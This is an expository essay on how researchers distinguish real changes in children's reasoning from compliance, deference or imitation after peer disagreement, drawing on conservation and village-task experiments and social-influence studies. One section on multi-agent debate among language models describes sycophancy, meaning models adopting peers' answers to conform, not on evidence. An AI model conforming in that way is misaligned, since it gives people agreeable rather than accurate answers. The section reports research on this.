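# Telling genuine cognitive change from compliance in studies of peer disagreement

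## Why a changed answer is ambiguous

Research on peer disagreement concerns what happens when two people give different answers to the same problem and have to settle on one. Much of it comes from developmental psychology, and involves mostly children between about five and eight working on problems that adults find trivial. Often one child ends up giving the other's answer. Psychologists want to know whether that child has learned anything, but they can't tell from the answer alone.

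Suppose an experimenter shows Nora, a six-year-old girl, and a boy called Sam two identical glasses of juice, and both children agree that the amounts are equal. The experimenter pours one glass into a taller, narrower one. Nora says that the tall glass now has more, and Sam says the amounts are still the same. They have to agree on a fair share before anyone drinks, so they argue, and after a few minutes Nora says "the same". She could have arrived at that answer in at least four ways.

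Nora may be complying, which means giving her partner's answer without believing it or without examining it. Sam will not give way, and saying "the same" ends the argument. Perret-Clermont (2022), in *Socio-cognitive conflict*, notes that children in these experiments may be less occupied with the problem than with concerns such as being polite, honouring a friendship, saving face or winning what they take to be a contest. If a concern like these changed Nora's answer, she should say that the tall glass has more when she is asked a week later with Sam out of the room.

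Or she may be deferring. She believes Sam's answer because he seems likely to be right, perhaps because he is older or sounded sure, but she doesn't understand why it is right. When asked alone, she should still say "the same" about the juice, but she can give little reason beyond Sam's word. If the tester then rolls a ball of clay into a sausage and asks whether there is still as much clay, Sam's answer about juice won't help her, and she will probably judge by the length.

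Imitation is reproducing the partner's answer or procedure, with or without understanding it. Sam said "it's the same because that one's thinner". When Nora is alone she repeats this, perhaps word for word, and so looks more competent than a child who merely defers. She might still say "the same" even after watching the tester drink some of the juice. Imitation describes what Nora does but not why she does it, so it overlaps with the other explanations. A child can also copy an explanation and understand it a few days later.

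The explanation that most interests developmental psychologists is cognitive change, meaning a new way of reasoning about a kind of problem that the person can use without the partner. If Nora's reasoning has changed in this way, she says "the same" when she is alone, can explain why, keeps her answer when the tester objects, and has a fair chance of answering the clay problem correctly.

If the tester does no more than repeat the juice question in Sam's absence, a return to "the tall one" suggests that Nora was complying. The other three explanations all predict "the same," so that answer can't distinguish between them. It doesn't rule out compliance either, since Nora may think the adult wants to hear it.

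### The juice and the village

The juice problem is the conservation task, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised to test whether a child knows that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. The child first establishes that two glasses hold equal amounts. The experimenter pours one into a glass of another shape, asks whether one has more or both have the same, and then asks why. Piaget relied mostly on the child's explanation. A child who understands conservation can typically say that nobody added or took away anything, that the new glass is taller but also thinner, or that one could pour the juice back and see. Piaget also used counter-suggestions, which are objections raised to see whether the child keeps and defends an answer. Psychologists call children who pass conservers and children who fail non-conservers, and they place children whose answers waver from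 one glass to the next in an intermediate group. Non-conservers can keep their answer even when reminded that the amounts were equal. In an interview that Piaget and Alina Szeminska published in 1941, a four-year-old named Clairette agreed that the amounts had been the same before the pouring but went on saying that she now had more.

Psychologists in Geneva added a spatial problem, the village task. In *Factores sociologicos y psicosociologicos del desarrollo cognitivo*, Mugny and Doise describe a version they ran with 133 children from two schools in the Barcelona area. The experimenter builds a small village of toy houses on a 50-centimetre square cardboard base, where a blue mark stands for a swimming pool. The child gets an identical set of houses and a second base, turned by 90 degrees, and must build the same village on it. The experimenter explains that a man who comes out of the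 pool must find the houses in the same places. The child may not walk round the table or turn either base.

In the easy item, the child only has to rotate the whole village by a quarter turn, and every child in the study could do that. In the hard items, the experimenter's base has a different orientation, so the child must also turn the village 180 degrees on its own axis, which swaps left with right and front with back. Mugny and Doise sorted the results into three levels. Children at the lowest level only do the quarter turn and ignore the pool's new position, except to avoid placing a house in it. Children at the middle level get one relation right, such as left and right, and the other wrong. Children at the top level get both right.

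The village task, unlike the juice task in its ordinary form, can make two children disagree when both are making the same kind of mistake. If two children at the lowest level sit on opposite sides of the table, each makes the usual mistake from a different side, so they build different villages. Neither has a correct answer for the other to copy.

Both tasks fit into the same sequence. Each child takes a pre-test alone. Some days later, the children work on the problem in pairs or, in a comparison group, without a partner. Each child then takes a post-test alone, and the researchers compare it with the pre-test. Mugny and Doise left a week between phases. Perret-Clermont describes a fuller form with two post-tests, generally about a week and about a month after the interaction, which lasted 8 to 15 minutes. Researchers also used the pre-test to look for partners whose views differed, but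 not so much that they couldn't follow each other. They looked for children who had never met, so that neither came in with an opinion of the other's "intellectual authority". This precaution is meant to reduce deference but cannot remove it, because a child can form an impression of who is clever in much less than eight minutes.

Children also change their answers without a partner. Susan Rose and Marion Blank argued in 1974 that an adult who asks the same question twice gives a child reason to think that the first answer no longer holds. Perret-Clermont reports that middle-class children were more likely than others to progress during the pre-test itself, apparently because the adult's questions gave them a point of view to argue with. The partner is therefore one possible explanation for a difference between pre-test and post-test.

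### Where the Geneva experiments came from

Perret-Clermont traces the idea of sociocognitive conflict to a dispute over teaching in the 1970s. Most teachers expected pupils to learn by imitating or memorising a correct demonstration. Piaget held that reasoning develops when a child's expectation conflicts with an observation or with another of the child's expectations, and the child has to reorganise their thinking. His colleague Bärbel Inhelder was studying how children work through both kinds of conflict. Jan Smedslund had argued in 1966 that "conflicts of communication" with other people played a key role. Younger researchers in Geneva pressed Piaget to create a chair of social psychology, and he invited Serge Moscovici, Claude Flament and then Willem Doise. Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont combined Piaget's and Smedslund's ideas in what they called sociocognitive conflict,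 a disagreement in which people have to settle both a shared problem and how they relate to each other. *Social interaction and the development of cognitive operations* (Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont, 1975) reported one spatial experiment and one with liquids, both favourable to the idea that coordinating with another child helps a child to reason. To make that case against the teachers' view, the researchers had to show that the gains were more than, in Perret-Clermont's words, "mere repetition of expressions heard, imitation or compliance".

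A changed answer is hard to interpret because the conflict is both social and cognitive, and two children can repair their relationship without solving the problem. Buchs, Darnon and colleagues, in *Conflits et apprentissage. Régulation des conflits sociocognitifs et apprentissage*, distinguish disagreements in which the partners concentrate on the task from those in which they concentrate on who is more competent. Disagreements about competence end either in *complaisance*, where one partner gives in, or in a contest, and both are generally worse for learning. To an observer, a child who gives in can look just like one who has been convinced.

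### Public agreement and private belief

Social psychologists had been studying a similar problem with opinions since the early 1950s. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recalls a doctoral study in which seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays. Pupils who were strongly encouraged to support the speaker, including with an assured reward, did so most often in their essays. But pupils given more freedom changed their attitudes more on a later questionnaire, even those who had written against the speaker.

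So public agreement can differ from private belief, but Kelman came to think that even this distinction was too coarse. Religious converts, for instance, may sincerely believe what they say and still need the group around them to keep believing it. Kelman (1958) therefore proposed three processes, each with its own conditions, in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*.

| Process | What the person cares about | Why the other person has influence | When the new opinion should appear |
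|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Approval, reward or punishment | Control over rewards and punishments | When the other person can observe it |
| Identification | A relationship that is part of the person's self-image | Attractiveness as a partner or role model | When the relationship is on the person's mind |
| Internalization | Fit with the person's own values | Credibility, meaning expertise and trustworthiness | Whenever those values bear on the issue |

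The 1958 experiment tested the last column. Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over the listeners, as attractive, as credible, or, in the control version, as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one that the speaker would supposedly see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one with neither observation nor a reminder. Opinions from the powerful speaker appeared only under observation. Opinions from the attractive speaker appeared only when students were reminded of the speaker, while those from the credible speaker appeared even without observation or a reminder.

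In Nora's case, a post-test has to remove both Sam's surveillance and reminders of him. Sending him out of the room ends the surveillance, but Nora is still reminded of him if the same adult brings out the same glasses at the same table.

The other scheme that later researchers use is slightly older. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard defined normative influence as influence to conform with another's positive expectations, and informational influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". They pointed out that the two usually occur together but can occur separately, as when people say something they disbelieve or accept a fact from an opponent they have no wish to please.

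Their experiment used 101 students and Solomon Asch's line-matching problem, in which the right answer is obvious and the other participants, who are working for the experimenter, unanimously give a wrong one. Face to face, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group over 36 judgments. When they answered by pressing buttons behind partitions, they made 5.92. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors rose to 12.47, although the panel lights gave students the same information as before and the prize was for being right. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others. The errors made behind partitions without a prize are harder to interpret. They may reflect trust in the others' eyesight, but many students had not realised that they were anonymous,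 so some of the social pressure probably remained.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that people who first wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper made fewer than three such errors on average, with or without partitions. They attributed this to pressure to conform to one's own earlier judgment. So an unchanged answer is ambiguous too. A child who sticks to "the tall one" may have considered and rejected Sam's argument, or may not want to be seen backing down.

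### Believing an answer and understanding it

Both schemes are good at separating what people say from what they believe, but neither separates believing an answer from understanding it, which matters more in the study of children's reasoning. Kelman's deepest category, internalization, depends on the credibility of the source. A student who followed the credible speaker's argument and a student who simply trusted an expert would both keep the new opinion on all three questionnaires. Kelman did expect internalized opinions to be more flexible and to carry over to other issues, and a further experiment in 1960 supported this, which brings the category closer to understanding. But the test for internalization is still whether an opinion fits a person's values, and it is hard to see how Nora's values bear on her answer about the volume of a glass.

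Informational influence has the same gap. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes its usual result as "private acceptance: real change in opinions", and gives the example of a traveller who follows the crowd to the baggage carousel. The traveller sincerely believes the carousel is ahead, but wouldn't know how to find one alone in another airport. In the terms used for Nora, this is deference, but both schemes group it with cognitive change.

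Genuine change need not be improvement. Suppose Nora leaves the argument convinced that width is what counts, and now says that the short, wide glass has more. Her reasoning has changed, and she keeps to it when Sam is absent, but she is still wrong. Reasoning can also improve while the answer stays wrong. Mugny and Doise count a child as having progressed if the child moves from the lowest level of the village task to the middle one, even though the houses are still in the wrong places. A hesitant conserver can also get worse after meeting a very persuasive non-conserver. A score of right answers does not separate whether a change is genuine from whether it is an improvement.

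Deference can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, Sam gets nine in ten such questions right, Nora gets six in ten right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and it is Sam about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.4, against 0.1 × 0.6 for Nora). If Nora knows all this and wants the right answer, she should take Sam's, just as adults sensibly rely on doctors and timetables. But taking his answer does not give her a way to answer the next question when he is away, so an experimenter should not record her change as a gain in understanding.

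### The same problem with language models

A similar ambiguity arises in computer scientists' work on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents (often copies of one model) answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), for example, ten agents answer over three rounds, and before the second and third each agent receives the other nine agents' reasoning and final answers. Researchers often judge such debates by how many answers change and whether the agents converge. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that neither measure shows that the peers helped. An agent may revise its answer merely because the prompt asks it to reconsider, much as a child may when asked a question twice. They therefore add a no-peer control, a matched run in which the agent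 reconsiders without seeing any other agent's answer. Even peer adoption, a change to an answer that another agent gave, can correct an error, introduce one, or replace one wrong answer with another.

The counterpart to compliance in language models is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user or another agent at the expense of accuracy. An agent that adopts a peer's answer may be sycophantic or may be using good evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) applied Deutsch and Gerard's distinction to six models, all since superseded. The prompt gave each model a preference, such as displaying apples in a meeting room, stated that other participants preferred bananas, and asked for a vote. With four such participants, four of the six models switched to the others' fruit more often when the prompt described the ballot as named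 than when it described it as anonymous. The choice has no correct answer, and a named ballot adds no information about fruit. In a separate condition, the prompt stated that the others had already seen the room's wall colour and lighting, and this raised conformity in five of the six models. A switch under the named ballot and a switch based on better information look the same in the record of votes. A full transcript adds the messages, but *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) points out that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed a model's decision, or which part of the peer's message changed it.

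## Testing the child alone afterwards

The obvious way to find out whether Nora was complying is to send Sam away and ask her again. Psychologists who use an individual post-test for this purpose rely on the argument that compliance needs a partner, and the partner is gone at the post-test, so if Nora still says "the same", she isn't complying. Even if both premises are true, the argument rules out only one of the four explanations for her answer. To conclude that Nora has understood something, a researcher must also assume that only understanding could make a child keep her answer after her partner has left, and that premise is much harder to defend.

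The first premise holds only for a child who doesn't believe the answer. A child who has never examined the answer can keep giving it when she is alone. Nora said her answer aloud, so she may also feel bound by it. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's study held on even to judgments they had only written down.

### Four-year-olds who know better

Children tend to drop their peers' answer when the peers can't hear them, at least when they can see that it is wrong. Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, sat four children from the same kindergarten in separate booths, each with a picture book. The left side of every double page showed a large father animal, a medium mother and a small baby, and the right side showed one of the three again. The children took turns saying which one was on the right. On some pages, one child's book differed from the other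 three. That child answered last, after hearing the three peers agree on an answer that didn't match the child's own book.

In the first experiment, 24 children were in this position. The task was easy for them, since they were right 97% of the time when they pointed silently before and after the spoken part. On the conflicting pages they gave their peers' answer 37.5% of the time, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once. The second experiment put 18 other children in the odd position and made some of their answers private. A lamp in the booth told the child whether to speak or to point, and only the experimenter could see the pointing. These children followed their peers on 31.5% of the conflicting pages when they spoke and on 9.3% when they pointed. Five of the 18 conformed more often than not when speaking, and none did when pointing.

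Even the 9.3% probably includes some mistakes. Each page showed two wrong animals, one that the peers had named and one that nobody had named, and children pointed to the unnamed one on 4.6% of the conflicting pages. If children mistakenly pointed to each wrong animal equally often, mistakes account for about half of the private "conformity". That is good evidence for the first premise. In a related experiment on how children and other apes pick up a strategy, Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014, *Children conform the behavior of peers*) found that children switched to their peers' strategy much more often while those peers were still present.

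But a five-year-old who builds the village wrongly, unlike a child looking at a picture of a large animal, has no correct private answer to go back to. If a partner makes her doubt her answer, she may have nothing better than the partner's answer to give in private, and she may give it sincerely. The evidence for reasoning tasks is also less direct. *Epistemic and relational conflicts in sharing identical vs. complementary information* (Darnon, Buchs and Butera, 2002) cites two Geneva studies from around 1980 in which children made lasting progress only if they had settled the disagreement by comparing points of view. Those who had complied lost the benefit. This is what the argument predicts, although the researchers had to judge from the children's behaviour who had complied.

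### An adult who disputed every answer

One Geneva experiment shows clearly how much results can change between the interaction and the post-test. Mugny, Levy and Doise published it in French in 1978 as *Conflit socio-cognitif et développement cognitif*, and a Portuguese version, *Conflito sócio-cognitivo e desenvolvimento cognitivo*, followed in 1981. They used the village task with three houses and a coloured mark that stood for a lake. From two Geneva schools they selected 72 children, aged from 5 years to 6 years 8 months, who had all performed at the lowest level on both hard items of the pre-test. This time the partner was the adult experimenter.

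The child built a village first. The experimenter then built another on a sheet beside it, explaining the placement of each house without mentioning left, right or distance from the lake, and asked whether the child agreed. If the child preferred her own village, the experimenter defended his. If she preferred his, he began to doubt it and said he might be wrong too. He kept this up, asking for reasons each time, until the child seemed stuck or it would have been unkind to go on. Giving in therefore didn't end the disagreement, which ought to have made compliance less attractive than it is with a stubborn classmate.

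Random assignment determined which kind of village the experimenter built. One group saw a correct village, and another saw one with one of the two relations right and the other reversed. A third group saw a demonstration below their own level, in which the experimenter slid the houses across without making the quarter turn that all the children could manage. For a fourth group, he placed the houses incoherently, so that they matched neither the right answer nor the child's. The control group built the same villages again with no demonstration or dispute.

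Mugny and colleagues counted a child as improved if she reached the middle or top level on at least one of the two hard items. The first post-test came immediately after the interaction and the second about two weeks later. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

| Adult's demonstration | Improved during the interaction | Improved immediately afterwards | Improved about two weeks later |
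|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 11 |
| Correct | 13 of 14* | 12 of 14* | 11 of 13* |
| Partly correct | 12 of 14* | 8 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Below the child's level | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15* | 8 of 15 |
| Incoherent | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 11 |

Two weeks later, the number of improved children in the group shown a partly correct demonstration had halved, although during the interaction it had seemed to work about as well as a correct one. Children mostly built villages at the level of the one beside them during the interaction, which Mugny and colleagues attribute to imitation, driven by what the children thought the experimenter expected and how competent he seemed. They also suspect that the partly correct demonstration kept the children's thinking from developing further, because a child who had adopted the experimenter's solution on the first item built the same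 village as he did on the second, which left them little to disagree about. Only one child in this group reached the top level at the first post-test.

In the group that saw the worse demonstration, the number of improved children instead rose from 7 to 10 once the experimenter had stopped building and arguing. The difference is only three children, but the paper's explanation is plausible, that it is hard to work out a new solution while an adult questions everything you do. If so, a partner's presence can hide real progress as well as produce apparent progress, and a researcher who scores only the joint session can make both mistakes.

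This is also the most interesting group because no one had shown these children a better answer. Several of them built a fully correct village at the first post-test, significantly more than in the partly correct group, and they can't have done so by copying. After two weeks, however, the evidence is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. The counts were 8 of 15 against 3 of 11 in the control group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time. The next section covers other experiments with wrong partners.

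Mugny and colleagues partly blame absences for the lack of a significant difference. Eight children missed the second post-test: four from the incoherent group, three from the control group and one from the group with the correct demonstration. But even if the three missing control children had all failed, the comparison would be 8 of 15 with 3 of 14, which still falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

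A follow-up with slightly younger children further supports the result. All of them saw the demonstration below their level. Of the 13 who had one session, 8, 7 and then 6 had improved at three successive post-tests. The other 14 had a second session with the experimenter after the first post-test. Of these, 9, 11 and then 10 had improved, and the group stayed significantly ahead of the original control group throughout. The second session also gave them practice that the control children didn't have, so it isn't clear how much of the stability came from the dispute.

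### What a delay adds

If Nora takes the post-test on the same day, she still remembers Sam's words, and perhaps the quarrel. Waiting should weaken both memories, but it's not obvious how long a researcher has to wait. One estimate comes from a judgment that involves no reasoning. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Huang, Kendrick and Yu asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces, told them how a peer group had supposedly rated each one, and had them rate the faces again later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the participants were Chinese college students who rated 280 photographs on an 8-point scale. After each face, they saw a purported average from 200 other students, which matched their own rating a quarter of the time and was otherwise one to three points higher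 or lower.

Students who came back after one or three days had moved towards the group, but those who came back after seven days or three months showed no detectable shift. The researchers concluded that the group had briefly changed private opinions, since mere compliance would not have lasted for days. Developmental psychologists make the same argument about Nora, but the conclusion here is more modest, since nobody would say that these students had come to understand the faces better.

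Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, found the effect in children too, using a similar procedure with 90 faces. When 37 six-year-olds rated the faces again a day later, their ratings had risen by about 0.22 points for faces that peers had rated higher and fallen by about 0.09 for faces that peers had rated lower. The difference between these changes was only marginally significant across all the faces, but it was clear for faces the children had first given middling ratings. In an earlier experiment with a 30-minute delay, six-year-olds shifted their ratings but five-year-olds didn't. So a peer's rating can still influence a child of Nora's age the next day, even if she has learned no reason to change her mind.

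If answers about juice faded at the same rate as ratings of faces, a post-test the next day would be too early, and the one-week gap that Mugny and Doise used in Barcelona would be long enough. I would not rely much on this comparison, because a student can hardly remember 280 separate averages, whereas Nora has to remember two words from one argument.

Some gains also appear only after the session is over. Howe and Zachariou, in *Small-Group Collaboration and Individual Knowledge Acquisition*, review four decades of research on group work and cite Howe, McWilliam and Cross (2005) among several studies in which children progressed after the group had met. The disagreement seems to have set them thinking, so that they reached a conclusion later and on their own. Larrain, Freire and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Peer-Group Argumentative Dialogue on Delayed Gains*, report the same pattern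 in science lessons. Their intervention group did no better than the comparison group on an immediate post-test but scored significantly higher on a delayed one. Students whose groups made more argumentative remarks per minute also did better on the delayed test.

Compliance can't easily explain a gain that appears late. A child who gives in, or who memorises an answer, should do best straight away and worse later. A late gain could still come from somewhere else, such as a lesson or a conversation at home, so it is weak evidence without a comparison group tested after the same delay.

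There is another reason to think that post-test gains are more than answers carried over from the session. If they were only that, children whose groups had agreed on good answers should improve most. But in much of Howe's work with 8- to 12-year-olds, the quality of the ideas a group agreed on was unrelated to how much its members improved. When the task was to find out which factors mattered, such as the friction or angle of a slope, groups that never agreed did as well as groups that did. Howe and Zachariou then tested 90 students aged 10 to 22, who worked in pairs to predict the path of a ball dropped from a balloon. Some weeks later, improvement was again related to having exchanged differing opinions, and had little relation to the pair's joint conclusions. In this study, however, the computer also showed each pair how the ball really falls, so the students had a source of correct answers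 besides each other.

A late test can also reveal harm. Darnon and colleagues had psychology students study texts with a confederate who provoked a disagreement about the content, a disagreement about who was more competent, or no disagreement. The students who had argued about competence learned less than those who had argued about content. They also did worse than the students who had not disagreed, but only after a delay.

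### The tester and the remembered answer

The second premise, that the partner is gone, is doubtful in the experiment that makes the best case for post-tests. The partner in the village study was the experimenter, and Mugny and colleagues mention no other adult taking over for the post-tests. The post-tests removed his village and his objections, but a child who wanted to please him probably still could. In the picture-book study, the private answers were hidden only from the other children. A tester who knows nothing about the interaction would help, though a child may try to work out what any adult wants to hear.

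This objection is weak for the children who saw the demonstration below their level. If they had followed the experimenter to please him, they would have built a worse village, but 10 of 15 built a better one. The objection is much stronger for the children who saw the correct demonstration. They kept their gains best, with 11 of 13 still improved after two weeks, but their success has the most possible explanations, since they may have understood the rotation, trusted the adult, or wanted his approval.

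The children may instead have remembered where the houses went. The post-tests used the same two hard items as the interaction, with three houses each, so a child who had watched an adult place them correctly could rebuild the arrangement from memory. Testing the child alone doesn't rule this out, and two weeks may not be long enough for the child to forget. The juice task is more vulnerable because the child only has to remember the answer "the same". Researchers can also ask for reasons or set a new problem, which later sections discuss. Within this experiment, the only protection is again the comparison with the group that had no correct village to remember.

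Forgetting causes the opposite error, making real change look like compliance. Of 33 improvements at the first post-test, 25 were still there at the second. The other eight children may have been complying with the experimenter, but they may also have had a real but fragile idea and lost it. Going back to an old answer is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. In all, 30 children had improved by the second post-test, so at least five of them had not improved at the first.

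### Asking the same question twice

A post-test repeats a question, which Rose and Blank argued may suggest to a child that her first answer was wrong. In the ordinary juice task, children are also asked the question twice, before and after the pouring, so some who understand conservation may fail. Dropping the first question made the task easier for children in some experiments but not in others.

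Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, looked for the effect with a modified task. They tested 104 first-graders, aged 7 to 8, from a suburb of Belgrade. In this version the experimenter poured the juice into a glass of exactly the same shape, so that nothing looked different, and then repeated the question. Fifty-eight children changed their answer, even though there was no taller glass to mislead them.

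The same children also took the standard task, and the results don't fit the idea that repetition explains everything. Eleven of the 58 who changed their answer in the modified task passed the standard one. Of the 46 who held firm, 28 failed it, presumably because many of them didn't grasp conservation. The order of the tasks also mattered. When the modified task came first, 34 of 50 children changed their answer in it, and those who did were more likely to fail the standard task afterwards. When the standard task came first, only 24 of 54 changed, and performance on the two tasks was unrelated. Baucal and colleagues suggest that a repeated question puzzles children most when nothing has happened to justify it.

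They also recorded pairs of children working on the tasks together. In one recording, a girl says that two identical glasses hold the same amount, but the experimenter is already repeating the question. She then inspects the glasses, decides that one is fuller "for one line", and persuades her partner, a boy who had also said they were equal. In another, two girls go from "the same" to "less" and "more" and back to "the same" as the experimenter keeps asking. Some of these children may have noticed a real difference of a millimetre or so, but they looked for it only after the experimenter repeated the question.

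Repeating a question can mislead a researcher in either direction about whether Nora has changed her mind. Within a single juice task, the correct answer to the first question is "the same", so a child who takes the second question as a correction switches to "different" and looks less capable than she is. Between the pre-test and the post-test, repetition can make Nora look more capable than she is. Her old answer was "the tall one". If she thinks the adult is asking again because that was wrong, she has only two other answers to choose from, and the right one is the one she has just heard Sam defend.

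The village task is less open to this, because most of the many ways to change a village don't improve it. Repetition alone did little in the control group, where 3 of 14 children and later 3 of 11 had improved. The incoherent demonstration is an even better check. An adult questioned everything those children built, which was a strong hint that their first answer was wrong, but only 2 of 15 did better immediately afterwards. A study with juice would need a similar group, in which children hear someone doubt their answer as often as Nora did but never hear the right one.

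## Comparison groups and partners who are wrong

By the time of her post-test, Nora is a few weeks older, has answered the same questions twice, spent some minutes handling the juice, heard Sam's opinion and dealt with someone who thought she was wrong. Before crediting the disagreement, a researcher needs to know how children do after going through everything except the disagreement. No single group can provide that comparison, so experimenters have used several, each missing a different part of the experience.

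| What the comparison children do | What can no longer explain Nora's lead over them | What might still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tests and nothing else | Growing older, school lessons, repeated testing | Practice with the problem, or anything about the partner |
| Work on the same problems alone | Practice | Hearing Sam's answer and reasons |
| Watch a pair without joining in | Hearing the answers and reasons | Having to answer, handle the materials and reach agreement |
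| Meet two conflicting answers without a partner | Seeing that two answers conflict | Having a person insist on the other answer |

Children who take only the tests are a weak comparison group. In the 1975 Geneva experiment with liquids, non-conservers and intermediate children shared out juice with two conservers, and more of them progressed than in a group that took only the tests. But according to *Social Interaction, Verbal Communication, and Cognitive Development* (Weinstein, 1984), the children with partners also had an extra session of pouring juice between glasses of different shapes. Some of them might have learned from the pouring.

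The village task can produce a contradiction without a partner. The usual mistake depends on where a child sits, so a child who works first on one side of the table and then on the other contradicts herself. Doise and Mugny compared such children in 1979 with pairs who sat on opposite sides, and the pairs progressed more. They concluded that conflict between people leads to more progress than conflict within one person's head. That may be right, but a child working alone has nobody to defend her first village after she moves. She can forget it or never notice that the two villages differ, so the pairs may have faced more contradiction as well as a more social kind.

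### Taking part and looking on

To find out whether the information in an argument is enough, Weinstein and Bearison (1985), in *Social interaction, social observation, and cognitive development in young children*, had some children watch others work. Weinstein's dissertation gives the details. The 80 first-graders came from three schools in a lower-middle-class part of New York City and were about six and a half years old. On a test of six conservation problems, they scored a point for each problem only if they gave both the right answer and an acceptable reason. Non-conservers scored 0 or 1 and intermediate children 2 or 3. The study excluded the few who scored higher, so no child had a fully competent partner.

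Twenty pairs, each with one non-conserver and one intermediate child, worked through the problems about a week later. The experimenter asked them to explain their views to each other and agree on an answer, and never told them who was right. A third child sat beside each pair, with instructions to watch without talking. Another 20 children did the problems alone. About two weeks after that, everyone took a parallel test individually. The scores below are averages out of six.

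| Group | Non-conservers, before and after | Intermediate children, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with a partner | 0.15, then 3.65 | 2.45, then 4.85 |
| Watched a pair | 0.30, then 0.60 | 2.10, then 1.70 |
| Worked alone | 0.20, then 0.20 | 2.20, then 2.40 |

Nine of the 20 non-conservers who had a partner now scored four or more, as did 17 of the 20 intermediate children. No non-conserver in the other two groups scored that high. The observers didn't do significantly better than children who had worked alone, although many had nodded or shaken their heads while following the discussion. The children who took part in the discussions also gave more explanations that they hadn't heard before. Neither practice with the problems nor merely hearing what the pairs said can account for differences of this size.

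It is less clear that disagreement accounts for the gains. Weinstein went through the recordings and counted every time one child contradicted what the other had just said. The count was not significantly correlated with how much the children gained (r = −0.15). Six of the 20 pairs never openly disagreed, and their non-conservers gained 3.83 points on average, compared with 2.33 in pairs with more than ten disagreements. The published article nevertheless concludes that the results support a sociocognitive conflict account. Weinstein attributes the lack of correlation to the pairs arguing too little and to contradiction counts being too crude a measure. Buchs and colleagues describe a later study by Bearison and colleagues in which only children who had between five and eight explained conflicts did better than a control group. Weinstein looked for a similar peak at moderate levels of disagreement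 but didn't find one.

A pair could also have avoided disagreeing because the non-conserver went along with everything the intermediate child proposed, as a compliant child would. The non-conservers in these pairs gained as much as the others. Intermediate children got two or three of the six pre-test problems right, with good reasons, so their partners had some correct answers and reasoning to copy.

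Observers heard the same answers and reasons and gained almost nothing, so copying could explain the pairs' gains only if taking part helped. But unlike the pairs, the observers didn't have to say what they thought and couldn't handle the clay and the blocks, and the experimenter didn't ask them "What do you think?" after ten seconds of silence. Observers who had to write down or whisper an answer to each question would make a closer comparison. The experiment is strong evidence that taking part helps, but weak evidence that arguing is the reason.

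### Watching someone who is right

In other experiments, children learned a great deal by watching. In a 1972 study reviewed by Weinstein, Rosenthal and Zimmerman showed non-conserving first-graders an adult who answered six conservation problems correctly. The children improved compared with a control group, both on those problems and on a parallel set. In work that began in the late 1970s, Robert and colleagues also found that watching someone answer correctly could be enough to produce lasting gains that extended to other problems. But in a 1974 study by Murray, watching a conserving child helped only children who already passed one of two problems, and those who had failed both made no progress.

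These results are compatible with those of Weinstein and Bearison, because the observers in New York had no one reliable to watch. They saw two children who were often wrong, sometimes in different ways, and an experimenter who never corrected them. Zimmerman and Blom came close to testing this in 1983. Some of their non-conservers watched two adults who both answered correctly, and others watched one adult defend the right answer while another defended the wrong one. The children who saw the adults agree learned more. Weinstein objects that watching other people argue is not what Piaget meant by conflict, since the child has no contradiction of her own to resolve. That is fair, but a child can still pick up the right answer from someone who states it clearly and consistently.

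In 1975, Botvin and Murray had some non-conserving first-graders discuss the problems with conservers until they agreed, while others only watched conservers answer. Both groups did better than a control group, by about the same amount. Botvin and Murray concluded that imitation could explain the effect of the discussion "more parsimoniously." If Nora improves after arguing with Sam, who was right all along, comparing her with children who worked alone can't show that the arguing helped, because she may have copied his answer.

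### Two children who are both wrong

One way to rule out copying is to give Nora a partner who is also wrong. If neither child knows the answer at first and one of them later gives it, she can't have copied it from the other. The village study in which an adult demonstrated something below the children's own level relied on this argument, as did an earlier experiment with pairs of children.

In *Socio-cognitive conflict and structure of individual and collective performances*, Mugny and Doise (1978) gave children aged 5 to 7 the village task and then paired them by level. Each child at the lowest level worked with a partner at the lowest, middle or top level, and some children at the middle level worked together. A week later each child took the test alone.

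When a child from the lowest level worked with one from the middle level, they could together solve items that neither had solved on the pre-test, and both did better afterwards. The less advanced child may have improved by following her partner's example, since he already got one of the two spatial relations right. Kuhn found in 1972 that children changed most after watching an adult whose reasoning was one stage above theirs. The more advanced child's gain is harder to explain this way, because his partner's villages were worse than his own and copying them would have lowered his level. Buchs and colleagues take this as evidence that the children reorganised their thinking.

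Pairs in which both children were at the lowest level made no progress, because they used the same strategy and found nothing to disagree about. These pairs are a more useful comparison than an observer group because the children had a partner, a conversation, the materials and a shared task, and lacked only the conflict. Their lack of progress rules out the idea that company alone helps.

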